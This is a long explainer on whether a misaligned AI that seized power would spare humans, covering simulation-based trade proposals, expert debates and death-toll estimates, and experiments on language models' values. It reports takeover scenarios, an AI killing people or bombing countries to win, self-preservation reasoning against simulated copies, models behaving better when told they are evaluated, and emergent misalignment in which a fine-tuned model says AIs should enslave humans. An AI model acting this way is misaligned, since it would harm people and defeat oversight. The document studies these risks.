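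Some AIs might want things that the simulators could not decently give them. An AI that only wanted paperclips would be easy to reward, but one that had learned from human data might have strong wishes about what should happen to people or animals. Matolcsi suggests that if an AI loved hunting foxes, the simulators could offer it thirty planets of unconscious robot foxes instead of ten planets of real ones. But an AI that wanted to dominate real people might accept no substitute. It would then have no reason to cooperate, even if it was sure that it was being simulated.

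The plan would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. The simulators would reduce the reward for each person killed, but an AI racing against rivals would care much more about winning. If it could reach 10²¹ stars, raising its chance of winning by even one in a trillion would be worth a billion stars. Matolcsi expects that the AI would bomb the United States if this helped it take over, but would not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason.

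### The people and AIs inside the simulations

Each simulated Earth would appear to contain eight billion people, and the simulators would deliberately put them in the power of a misaligned AI. The simulators would have to let the AI go far enough to show what it intended, and some of these people might suffer or die before they intervened.

Matolcsi's rule is that every being the simulators create should end up glad to have existed. He would prefer the simulated people and animals to be philosophical zombies, which behave as if conscious but experience nothing. Alternatively, willing actors from outside the simulation could play them. If the AI would notice the difference, he would use conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough that even those who had suffered would be grateful. He acknowledges that not everyone thinks later happiness can make up for every harm.

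Zombies may not be possible in practice. An AI that had taken over could examine people's brains, and on Chalmers's functionalist view, a simulated brain accurate enough to pass close inspection would probably be conscious. Using actors would avoid this problem only if the simulators could also fake the brains.

The simulators must be willing to create conscious AIs and deceive them about where they are. If they created only AIs without consciousness, a conscious AI would know that it was in base reality and that nobody would reward it for sparing people. Matolcsi thinks the simulators would owe something even to AIs that refused to cooperate. He is unsure whether it would be right to tamper with an AI's thoughts, for instance by making it underestimate how often civilisations succeed.

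Matolcsi's rule leaves one gap. An AI that is constantly miserable and can never become glad that it exists could infer that no decent civilisation would have created it in a simulation, and might then feel free to kill everyone. Matolcsi would accept this danger rather than create such AIs on purpose.

The survivors would avoid most of these problems if they could make accurate predictions without creating any minds. One participant in the discussion preferred this method, but Matolcsi doubts that anyone could predict a complicated agent's decisions that accurately without in effect running the agent.

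### Why a reward differs from a threat

Soares thinks a sensible AI would ignore threats, because agents that give in to threats invite more of them. He uses "threat" to mean committing to make things worse for an AI to change what it does, even though doing so leaves you somewhat worse off. If people in a surviving branch created many copies of an AI and made the copies suffer for the original's disobedience, the original should ignore this, and the people would have no good reason to continue.

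By contrast, a paperclip-maker in base reality that refuses the offer of ten planets keeps everything it would have had without the offer. A simulated one may still get a server to run on if it refuses, and it would never have existed without the plan. Matolcsi wants every AI to gain from its creation, partly because he thinks this is right and partly so that AIs will not treat his offer as a threat.

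This distinction is less clear for an AI that wants only to survive and thinks it could be any of its copies. Suppose it would certainly have survived in base reality, and the simulators make nine copies of it. If it harms people and the simulators then give each copy a 25% chance of living, its overall chance of survival falls from 100% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about 33%. Soares says that AIs which judge their prospects this way should treat the plan as a threat and ignore it. The simulators could avoid the problem by letting every copy live whatever it did, but then an AI that wanted only to survive would gain nothing by sparing anyone.

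## Analogies with human kindness, and estimates of human survival

An AI might spare humans without getting anything in return if it cared about them even slightly. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings anyone has observed, and many of them care at least a little about weaker creatures. People who think about AI takeover disagree about how much we can infer from this one example.

### The argument from one kind species

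Christiano made the case for slight care in 2023, in a series of replies to Soares. By this he meant wanting whichever weak agents happen to exist to get what they want. Someone who cares about cows in this way cares about the actual cows, and would avoid doing anything to them that the cows would find perverse if they understood it. Merely liking how cows look is a different motive, because prettier cow-shaped objects would satisfy it better.

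Christiano thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting such creatures. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is about $100 million and a trillionth is about $100. He expects humanity would spend more than $100 a year on almost anything, including the good treatment of fictional characters. An AI that wouldn't give up even a trillionth of its resources for weaker minds would therefore be at least a million times less kind than humans. He sees no good reason to be confident that AIs will be like that.

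He also argues that a mind with many different preferences is more likely to have a kind one. Suppose each of an AI's preferences controls an equal share of its resources and has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being kind. An AI with only one preference will almost certainly spend nothing on weaker minds. An AI with a trillion preferences will have about a million kind ones, so it will almost certainly spend about a millionth of its resources on weaker minds. The average amount of kindness is the same in both cases, but the AI with more preferences is much more likely to have some.

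This argument works only if the preferences are fairly independent, as Christiano notes. An AI's preferences all come from the same training, so nearly all of them might lack kindness for the same reason. The argument also works only if p is at least as large as the share of resources needed to spare people, which may be about a billionth.

His last reason is that a kindness this small would hardly slow an AI's growth. If an AI spent a millionth of its output on humans in every generation of its industry, that industry would be only 0.1% smaller than a selfish rival's after a thousand generations. Training and competition would therefore do little to remove the motive.

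One objection is that kindness may be an accident of human history, which we single out only because we happen to have it. Humans also like art, but that is no reason to expect an AI to like it. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would be kind, whatever the species itself was like.

### A particular history and a narrow target

Soares thinks that humans inherited their goodwill towards strange beings, and that other minds won't necessarily find it compelling. Yudkowsky has listed about ten features of human history that helped to produce this goodwill. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours and weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of who owed them what. They also used empathy to predict other people. In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky might give aliens a 5% chance of being nice and AIs trained by present methods almost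 none.

Christiano thinks the length of the list counts against this conclusion. If ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, an alien species would probably have some of its own, since humans are unlikely to have been extremely lucky in all ten. Developers also train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well. His reply is persuasive about aliens but less so about AIs, because developers who reward an AI for treating people well can see only its behaviour.

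Christiano takes one difference between humans and AI more seriously. Evolution shaped human motives when our ancestors were much less intelligent than we are, and has had little time to change them since, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness reduced the AI's reward, training might eventually remove it, though he thinks kindness would have to be a serious disadvantage in many cases for that to happen.

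Soares also doubts that people are kind in the required sense of helping others get what they want. He might pay $5 for all the world's fish to get what they want, but he would rather spend it on helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship, even though fish don't want this. If humans met a young alien civilisation, he thinks they would teach it about friendship instead of granting its wishes. An AI might likewise have its own ideas about what humans should become.

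Christiano answers that ordinary people who want to help someone ask first, and try something else if that person hates the idea. Soares is less worried about help that people would refuse than about a series of changes, each of which they would accept, that leads to an outcome they would have hated at the start. Another participant suggested that anyone afraid of ruining the aliens could leave them alone. This is a good reply, since leaving people alone requires much less understanding of them than improving their lives does, but the AI would have to prefer leaving them alone to improving them.

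After the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and change them to suit itself. He said the argument might support a probability of at least one in a thousand.

In their 2025 online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating an AI's alignment as a single quantity. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind, and it might not leave humans any share of the future. An AI with every human value except the love of novelty, for example, might find the best possible day and make everyone repeat it forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to happen, but the example shows that an AI with most of our values could still make a future we would hate.

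They also doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever it happened to read about. They think this tendency may be a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure. An AI that had it might care about hell as much as heaven, unless it was also biased towards the things people speak of fondly. Even if an AI came to want free people to get what they want, its other preferences would probably distort that wish.

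The argument about distortion gives more reason to fear how an AI would treat people than to expect it to kill them. A person an AI had altered slightly might still count as a survivor. Greenblatt counts changes as death only if they turn someone into an extremely different person, or if the person did not consent to them and would consider them about as bad as dying.

### What people do to other animals

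Governments have protected roughly a sixth of the world's land, which is far more than a millionth. Most countries have also given up commercial whaling, although whales can do nothing for us in return. Some of this is self-interest, because people enjoy wild places and depend on forests for clean water, but many people give money to protect animals they will never see.

People can also care about creatures very unlike themselves. In the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the filmmaker Craig Foster, who dived every day off South Africa to visit an octopus that came to trust him and ride on his hand. The common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than half a billion years ago. If human kindness can extend that far beyond the people it evolved to help, an AI's kindness might extend beyond its developers.

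Carlsmith's other example is less encouraging. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, talking to and filming them. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Werner Herzog, who made a film about him, saw in the bears' faces only "a half-bored interest in food". Bears evolved too, so evolution alone doesn't produce kindness towards other species. Carlsmith adds that an AI, unlike a bear, would understand us very well, but it might still feel no more for us than the bear did for Treadwell.

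People probably treat their pets better than any other animals. Americans alone spend about $150 billion a year on them, which is over a thousandth of what the world produces. But people have also changed these animals to suit themselves. Breeders gave pugs flat faces that make it hard for many of them to breathe, and owners have most of their cats and dogs neutered. If an AI were as fond of us as we are of dogs, it might feed us well but also decide which of us could have children.

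Farming is the strongest evidence against human kindness. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. One participant in the debate objected to Christiano that we spend far more on harming animals than on protecting them, so an AI with a little kindness towards humans might still have stronger motives to harm us.

Christiano would say that people kill animals to get something they want, but not for trivial gains. Most people would lose much more than a billionth of what they value by giving up meat. An AI that had already taken control would gain so little by killing humans that it could spare them even if it were no kinder than a typical meat-eater. Farming is therefore a better analogy for an AI that wanted to do something in particular with humans than for one that only wanted their atoms.

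Accidental extinctions are closer to what Christiano and Greenblatt fear from an AI's industry. A 2006 survey of the Yangtze found no baiji, a species of river dolphin. Hardly anyone had wished the dolphins harm. They died in fishing gear and in collisions with ships, in a river that dams and pollution had damaged. Many people would have liked to save them, and it would have taken a very small share of China's output, but nobody did enough in time. Greenblatt says that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small priorities well when those priorities are unrelated to their other work. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at it.

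Humans also differ greatly in how kind they are and to whom. One commenter observed that our kindness depends on whom we count as one of us, and that people have often shown outsiders none. An AI that learned kindness from humans might also learn to exclude outsiders. Developers would have tried to make any AI respect people's wishes. An AI that seized power would have overridden those wishes, which is some evidence that it cared about people less than most AIs would.

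### Peaches, apples and galaxies

Even if an AI wanted humans to survive, a weak preference might not be enough to save them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes, considering an AI that would have to give up a galaxy to preserve the Earth, compared the choice to buying fruit. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and has no special desire for variety, buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of their money on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but use every galaxy for something it liked better.

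Consider an AI that wants paperclips and also puts some value on human survival. Let N be the number of paperclips it could make with everything within its reach, and c the fraction of these it would lose by sparing humans. If each paperclip is worth as much to it as the last, and human survival is worth v paperclips, it should spare humans only if

v > cN

If c is a billionth, cN is the number of paperclips the AI could make from about 20 galaxies. An AI willing to give up a solar system for us would still let us die.

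Now suppose that the AI has diminishing returns, so that doubling the number of paperclips always adds the same amount of value. Its value is then the logarithm of the number of paperclips, plus an amount k if humans survive. By sparing humans it loses −ln(1 − c), which is almost exactly c when c is small. It should therefore spare them if

k > c

This condition doesn't depend on N. However many galaxies the AI can reach, it will give up a billionth of them for humans if their survival adds more than a billionth to its value on this scale.

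An AI could also divide its resources among its concerns, as a government does with its budget. It would then keep humans alive whenever their share was large enough. Another commenter pointed out that the AI might have a great many other concerns. If it divided everything equally among a trillion of them, humans would get a trillionth. On Greenblatt's estimates, that might be enough to keep them as uploads, but not to preserve the Earth. Christiano's argument has a similar limit. An AI with more preferences is more likely to have a kind one, but each preference gets a smaller share.

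Greenblatt replied that he would call the peaches example a slight preference. By slight care he means a willingness to give up perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the humans who happened to be using some of it. But he thinks many humans have a different kind of motive, and that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

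His critic thought this described people, who often behave like committees of competing desires, better than it described AIs trained to get as much reward as possible. Someone else argued that caring about shares rather than totals is a human failure to grasp large numbers, and that a mind with the same habit would be worse at many other things. That seems too strong, because a mind can count galaxies correctly and still value each additional one less, just as a billionaire may understand what another million dollars is and not care much about it.

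The critic also worried that an AI's answers might make it seem kinder than it was. If someone asked it to choose between a preserved Earth and other uses for a galaxy, it might sometimes choose the Earth. But to preserve the Earth in practice, it would have to make the same choice at every stage of a long plan. If it had a one-in-ten chance of choosing the Earth at each of five independent stages, its chance of doing so at all five would be one in 100,000.

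### Whether slight care would last

An AI might start out kind and change its mind as it learned more. Oliver Habryka, who joined the debate between Christiano and Soares, compares this to how people stopped making offerings to the spirits they believed made their crops grow. They stopped because they had learned more about plants and no longer believed in the spirits, not because they had become crueller. He suspects that ideas like "what this weak creature wants" may also turn out to be confused, and that different minds would replace them with different ideas. He isn't sure that he himself would, on reflection, still give special weight to creatures that happen to be alive now.

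Greenblatt finds it implausible that most people, after thinking for long enough, would be willing to let humanity die out, and expects most would still want to spare those who wished to live. Habryka's argument is better as a reason for uncertainty than as a prediction, because if nobody can tell how an idea will change, it could also change in ways that leave humans safe.

Competition between AIs might remove slight care as well. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in July 2025, Carlsmith listed concern for the weak among the things that extreme competition might destroy. An AI with good values could often gather resources as fast as a ruthless one and use them differently only at the end. But Carlsmith imagines "locusts", which want only to grow and consume, and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An AI that wanted to use the galaxy for something else couldn't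 copy them without giving up what it wanted. A commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that defence will be easier than attack in space, in which case gentler AIs could keep much of what they had claimed.

Greenblatt argued similarly in the earlier debate that competition need not remove an AI's other values, because an AI that cares about the distant future can do whatever it takes to survive the competition and act on those values later. This strategy works better for making paperclips than for being kind to living people, because there will still be metal in a million years, but people need air and food throughout the competition. An AI that could not protect them and still compete might scan their brains and help them later.

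### Greenblatt's estimate

In September 2025, Greenblatt estimated how many people would die if a misaligned AI took over. He began with the chance that its industry would kill them. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone else would reward it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for instance because the AI is impatient, is racing against others, or never gets round to acting on it. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore

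0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70%. But he also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This would usually be enough, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which gives 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. The AI might also not want rapid industrial growth, and he ends up with roughly a 75% chance that its industry does not kill a large fraction of humanity.

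In the other 25% of cases it does, including the 15% in which it kills everyone. On average he expects industry to kill about 30% of people. About 15 percentage points of this come from extinction, 7 from other cases in which a large fraction die, and 7 from cases in which a smaller fraction die.

He then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
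| The AI's industry | 15% | Kills about 30% of people on average, including extinction |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5% | Kills about 25% of people on average, including extinction |

The figures for the takeover assume that industry doesn't cause extinction. Adding the three chances of extinction gives 24%. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. Greenblatt rounds the total to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of humanity that dies is

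0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half.

He doesn't explain the 35%, but his other figures imply something close to it. If humanity doesn't die out, industry kills an average of 14/85 of people, or 16%, and the takeover kills 20/95, or 21%. If an AI that wants to harm people adds another 4%, and the three are independent, about 37% die.

The 85% chance of a small motive strongly affects the result. In the comments, Greenblatt later estimated about a 35% chance that an AI itself cares enough to give up more than a ten-billionth of its resources. He estimated about a 75% chance that trade would give it enough reason to do so, provided that it takes such trades seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance that an AI has at least one of these motives would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%. But Greenblatt agrees that they are related, because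 both depend partly on how common kindness is among powerful minds, so the true figure is probably lower.

If nobody offered the AI anything in trade and the chance of failure stayed at 15%, the AI's own care would save people from its industry in only 0.35 × 0.85, or about 30%, of cases. Most of Greenblatt's optimism thus depends on trade with aliens, simulators or distant survivors. One commenter put the chance that the AI itself was nice at 25% at most, and said they would put the chance that trade would save people below 1% if they didn't doubt their own reasoning. Greenblatt also became slightly less optimistic, and raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

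Neither slight care for humans nor a promised reward would do much to prevent deaths during the takeover. One commenter feared that an AI unsure of winning might release an engineered virus. Greenblatt replies that human coups usually kill few people, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response while the AI was still weak. Critics answer that people who lead coups want subjects to rule and countries to trade with, whereas an AI may want neither. The comparison with coups is therefore fairly weak, but it shows that killing people isn't always the easiest way to gain power.

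### Why other forecasts differ

Christiano's estimate of how many people would die is close to Greenblatt's. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said that a takeover has "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists his estimates of a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one. The 22% is made up of 15% for the AIs that humans build and 7% for smarter AIs that those AIs build later. The 11% is half of the total takeover risk, but this ratio is only rough, because the 11% covers the first ten years after powerful AI arrives and some of the takeovers might come later.

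Christiano differs from Greenblatt more about why humanity might die. He thinks the most likely cause is fighting among powerful AIs. An AI that got ahead by a few days could take a much larger share of the future, even though the AIs as a group would gain almost nothing by hurrying.

Levin expects an AI takeover to kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone. He compares it to plane crashes, which seldom kill about half the people on board. He argues that if the oceans began to heat up, people would fight back, and the AI would either lose or have a reason to wipe them out. Hospitals, armies and power grids would keep most people alive until those systems failed, and then deaths would rise suddenly. He also thinks a rogue AI might behave irrationally and kill everyone at great risk to itself.

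He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny fraction of humanity alive without any power. He gives an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From this he concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. His figures produce that result if takeovers make up exactly the first two cases, and if half of humanity dies on average in the second:

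(29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 0.89

But this leaves out any takeover that kills fewer than 1% of people. If a fifth of his 63% were takeovers by AIs that cared slightly about humans, the average would fall to about 67%. Levin may have good reasons to think such takeovers are very rare, but his 89% depends on that assumption as well as on his argument that the death toll would be either very high or very low.

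Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that a takeover would kill everyone, as the title of their book suggests. Soares was more cautious in his 2023 exchange with Christiano, where he guessed that even an AI with some kind of care would leave people dead, apart from any copies that aliens might buy, but wasn't sure he would put the probability above 90%. He also counted it as death if an AI destroyed people's bodies and later ran a copy of their brains, because he thought most people would. Some of the gap between his estimate and Greenblatt's may therefore come from what each counts as survival.

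All these figures are personal judgements about an event nobody has observed. Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort". Another researcher, who made a list similar to Christiano's and got similar numbers, suspected that the match mostly showed how little information such numbers contain. Greenblatt and Christiano both say that even if their lower estimates are right, a takeover would be bad enough to justify great efforts to prevent it.

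The estimates also cover only humans. An AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as well would have to protect much more than people in shelters. And people who survived would have lost all power over the future. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 forum post, asked readers whether that loss of power alone should count as doom, and about 80% of the 21 who answered said no.

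## Experiments on how present AI models value other minds

A superintelligence might care slightly about people because it learned to in training. Nobody can test a superintelligence, so researchers test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to predict huge amounts of human writing and then go through further training that makes them useful assistants. Human writing is full of sympathy for people and animals, but it also often treats animals as food. From this writing, a model could learn the slight care that Christiano has in mind, or it could learn to care about some creatures and be indifferent to the rest.

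### Choosing between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, with no option for indifference. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, in case a model favoured an option because of its position.

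If a model's choices are consistent, one can give every outcome a score, which economists call its utility. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that each score varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ, so that a model chooses x over y with probability

P = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns a difference in standard deviations into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If x's average is one combined standard deviation higher, it picks x about 84% of the time. These scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models went round in circles, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, less than 1% of the time.

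To compare lives, the researchers asked about different numbers of people. The utility of N people from a given country usually fitted the curve

U = a ln N + b

Comparing two such curves gives an exchange rate, the number of people from one country whose lives have the same utility as one life from another. By this measure GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as 10 American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. A superintelligence with such priorities could care about humans and still sacrifice them whenever AIs could use the same resources.

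The exchange rates depend heavily on how much more a model values saving many people than saving a few. If two curves have the same slope a, and their values of b differ by 0.5, the exchange rate is e^(0.5/a). That is about 1.6 if a is 1, and about 12 if a is 0.2. A rate of 10 to 1 could therefore come from a strong bias, or from a slight bias in a model that values saving ten people only slightly more than saving one.

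The curve would also be bad for most of humanity if it held for very large numbers, because an AI that valued lives this way would get a large part of the available utility by saving a small town. Going from one survivor to 8,000 would add about two fifths as much utility as going from one to eight billion.

Critics doubt that the questions measure how much models value a life. One pointed out that a model may treat each option as news about the world. If an American has just recovered from malaria, the disease may be spreading in America, whereas a Nigerian's recovery is simply good news. A model could prefer the second without valuing Nigerians more. Defenders of the study replied that its questions about lives concerned terminal illness, which exists everywhere. But the critic found that the gaps between countries shrank greatly when the question made clear that the model could save only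 one group. Mazeika reported in the same discussion that the rates came much closer to one to one when models could reason before answering, as a superintelligence presumably would.

The biases may also come from forcing the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o compared the same countries on two scales. It again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, but when a five-point scale let it answer "No preference", it did so every time. The experiment covered only one model and nationalities, and an assistant that has learned to sound fair might choose the neutral answer even if it had preferences. An AI that could easily preserve everyone would not have to rank them, though, so its biases would matter less than how much it would give up for any of them.

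In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated a smaller version of the original study with five models and 50 outcomes. They had the models choose between outcomes in several contexts, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post, and collected 122,500 choices from each model. The broad ranking barely changed across contexts, and saving a life stayed above receiving money. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across contexts was about 2.5 times the smallest. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions, but in three of the other four contexts it did so for none of the regions.

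Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the context had changed what the models preferred or only their guesses about what the user wanted. For example, a model writing a school essay may just be predicting what a teacher would like to read. The stable part of the result is more useful here because it suggests that models learn the ordinary human view that lives matter more than money, though the exact exchange rates are much less reliable.

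The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it ranks prominent people, companies and countries rather than animals or AIs' lives. It also switches off the models' reasoning and discards refusals, so its results would not show whether a model consistently declined to rank people.

### Whether models act on their preferences

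A model might state a preference and then do nothing about it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences about policies and about saving people of different nationalities and religious groups, and animals of different species. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Three other models judged the entries in pairs without knowing which outcome each entry would fund.

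The models worked no harder for the outcomes they preferred. Over 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. Entries won about 77% of the time when the researchers had told the model how important it was to do well, so the tasks did leave room for improvement. Entries for a harmful cause won only about 40% of the time against entries for no cause, so the purpose of the competition did affect the models' work.

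This is a problem for anyone who hopes to bargain with an AI, since Matolcsi's plan assumes that an AI will act differently to earn a promised reward. It is weaker evidence against the idea that an AI might care slightly about other minds. An AI that had taken over would decide directly what to do with people, as the models did when they answered A or B, and would not have to write a better essay to save them. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed.

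Models' preferences sometimes affect their effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to questions with their choices in games that affected their own payoff, a partner's payoff and the environment. It uses only the last round of each game, when players have no later rounds to plan for. The most consistent mismatch between answers and choices was in how much money the models took for themselves. For partners and the environment, the mismatch depended on the game and the model, so a test in one situation may be weak evidence about another.

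### Paying to spare an animal

Developers train models to treat people well, so a model's treatment of animals may be better evidence of whether its concern extends to creatures it has no instructions to please.

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but called only 34% morally wrong. They condemned 49% of the statements about fur and 28% of those about meat, roughly in line with Western societies, which accept meat more readily than fur. More capable models did no better overall. One weakness is that an AI wrote the statements and the researchers counted them all as speciesist, though many people would see nothing wrong with praising a pigskin jacket.

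The same researchers gave seven models dilemmas from psychology in which two boats are sinking and only one can be rescued. The models chose to save one human over several animals more often than people do. But in other questions, they showed no preference between an animal and a human with equal mental abilities, and they tended to save the animal if it was more capable. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models may value mental ability rather than species. An AI with that value would favor humans over pigs, but it would be dangerous to humans if it compared their abilities with its own greater ones.

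*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would give up fuel to spare an animal. Each model drove two tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped, and the model could drive over the animal without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually took two units. In one example, a tractor started with 208 units, so swerving used about 1% of its supply. The tractors never ran out, so the models had almost no use for the fuel they saved by killing animals.

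The scoring criteria in the briefing were the crew's harvest and teamwork and, in one version, whether it acted as a moral agent. No version listed the animals as something to protect. The table gives the share of encounters in which each model drove over the animal.

| Model | Briefing mentions morality | Briefing does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
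| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Each model played 30 shifts with each briefing. All of them could use the controls, since they almost always avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor. The last two models in the table cannot reason before they answer.

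Without the line about morality, most of these models would not give up even a resource they didn't need to save an animal in front of them. Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig was "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". It looks as if the models lacked even slight care for the animals, though they may have taken the briefing as a full account of what mattered in the game. The merciful results are open to a similar doubt, because when the crew's score included morality, the models began their reasoning with the score and may have spared the animal to earn points.

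About a fifth of swerves used no extra fuel, but some models still drove over animals in those cases, apparently because they did not treat going round as worthwhile. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving took one unit of fuel and about 39% when it took eight. It seems to have had a weak motive of the kind Christiano describes, but this motive often failed to make it swerve even when swerving took little fuel.

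All nine models in the full study killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and they ran over boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. After a takeover, humans would be more like the boars, because nobody with any power would own them or want them back.

Reasoning led the models to spare more animals only if the briefing mentioned morality. With that briefing, Haiku 4.5 drove over 94.3% of animals when it could not reason and 4.5% when it could. Without the line about morality, it drove over nearly all of them either way. In this game, reasoning helped models apply a moral consideration they had been given, but rarely led them to raise one themselves. This is some evidence against the hope that intelligence alone produces concern for others, although a tractor game gives models little opportunity for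 moral reflection.

### Training concern in and out

Some developers now try to give their models this concern on purpose. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude that describes the values the company hopes to train into it. These include giving weight to the welfare of non-human beings as well as people. In the tractor game, when given the moral briefing, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 ran over only about four of some 700 animals, however much it reasoned. But the game cannot show how much of this is due to the constitution, since GPT-5.6 Terra did just as well and Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5 did so badly without the briefing.

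Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to add compassion to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They measured compassion with ANIMA, formerly the Animal Harm Benchmark, in which another model grades answers to 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and imaginary species. After training on about 3,000 invented documents that linked AI assistants with concern for animals, the model scored 77%. A version trained on compassionate answers to questions scored 40%. The comparison is uneven because the first version learned from about 27 times as much relevant text.

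The documents described institutions that considered animal welfare and became more efficient or innovative as a result, but included no instruction that the model should care about animals. A model could learn from this that compassion is useful, which would give it only an instrumental reason to be kind. However, the training also raised the model's scores for compassion towards humans, who did not appear in the documents, so the model may have learned something more general.

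The documents' advantage disappeared after Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the model on 5,000 ordinary examples of following instructions, none of them about animals, although their paper also lists durability among its results. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) also reports that later training weakened a model's previously acquired compassion, by an amount that varied with the subject. Companies use far more training of both kinds, so neither result shows what would happen to a frontier model. But they suggest that an AI could lose its concern for animals without anyone intending it, just because its later training was about something else.

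Further training can also make a model hostile. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave a user code with security flaws and didn't mention them. Nothing in the examples was about harming people. Afterwards, when asked open questions on unrelated subjects, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. The same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned what sort of character would secretly write bad code, as well as how to write it.

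*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later work that produced the effect in models from three other families by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The affected models could still refuse openly harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test might have missed the change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the harm spreads unevenly, and that a model's internal activity before the bad training can help predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

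These experiments suggest that a model's concern for others is part of its general character. If so, training a model to be honest might also make it kinder, but a fault in an unrelated part of its training might make it crueller. Most of the evidence comes from what the models said, and even Betley's model gave ordinary answers most of the time.

### From present models to a superintelligence

A model that recognises a test can behave well to pass it. Sonnet 5 hit 19% of animals with its tractor, but only 10% when Brazilek and colleagues told it that its shift was an evaluation, and 0.6% when they told it that the animals affected its score. Telling Haiku 4.5 only that it was in an evaluation changed its behaviour much less. In the main experiment, the researchers found no sign that the models that spared animals had guessed the real purpose. A superintelligence would be much harder to fool,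 and after a takeover it would know that nobody on Earth could penalise it.

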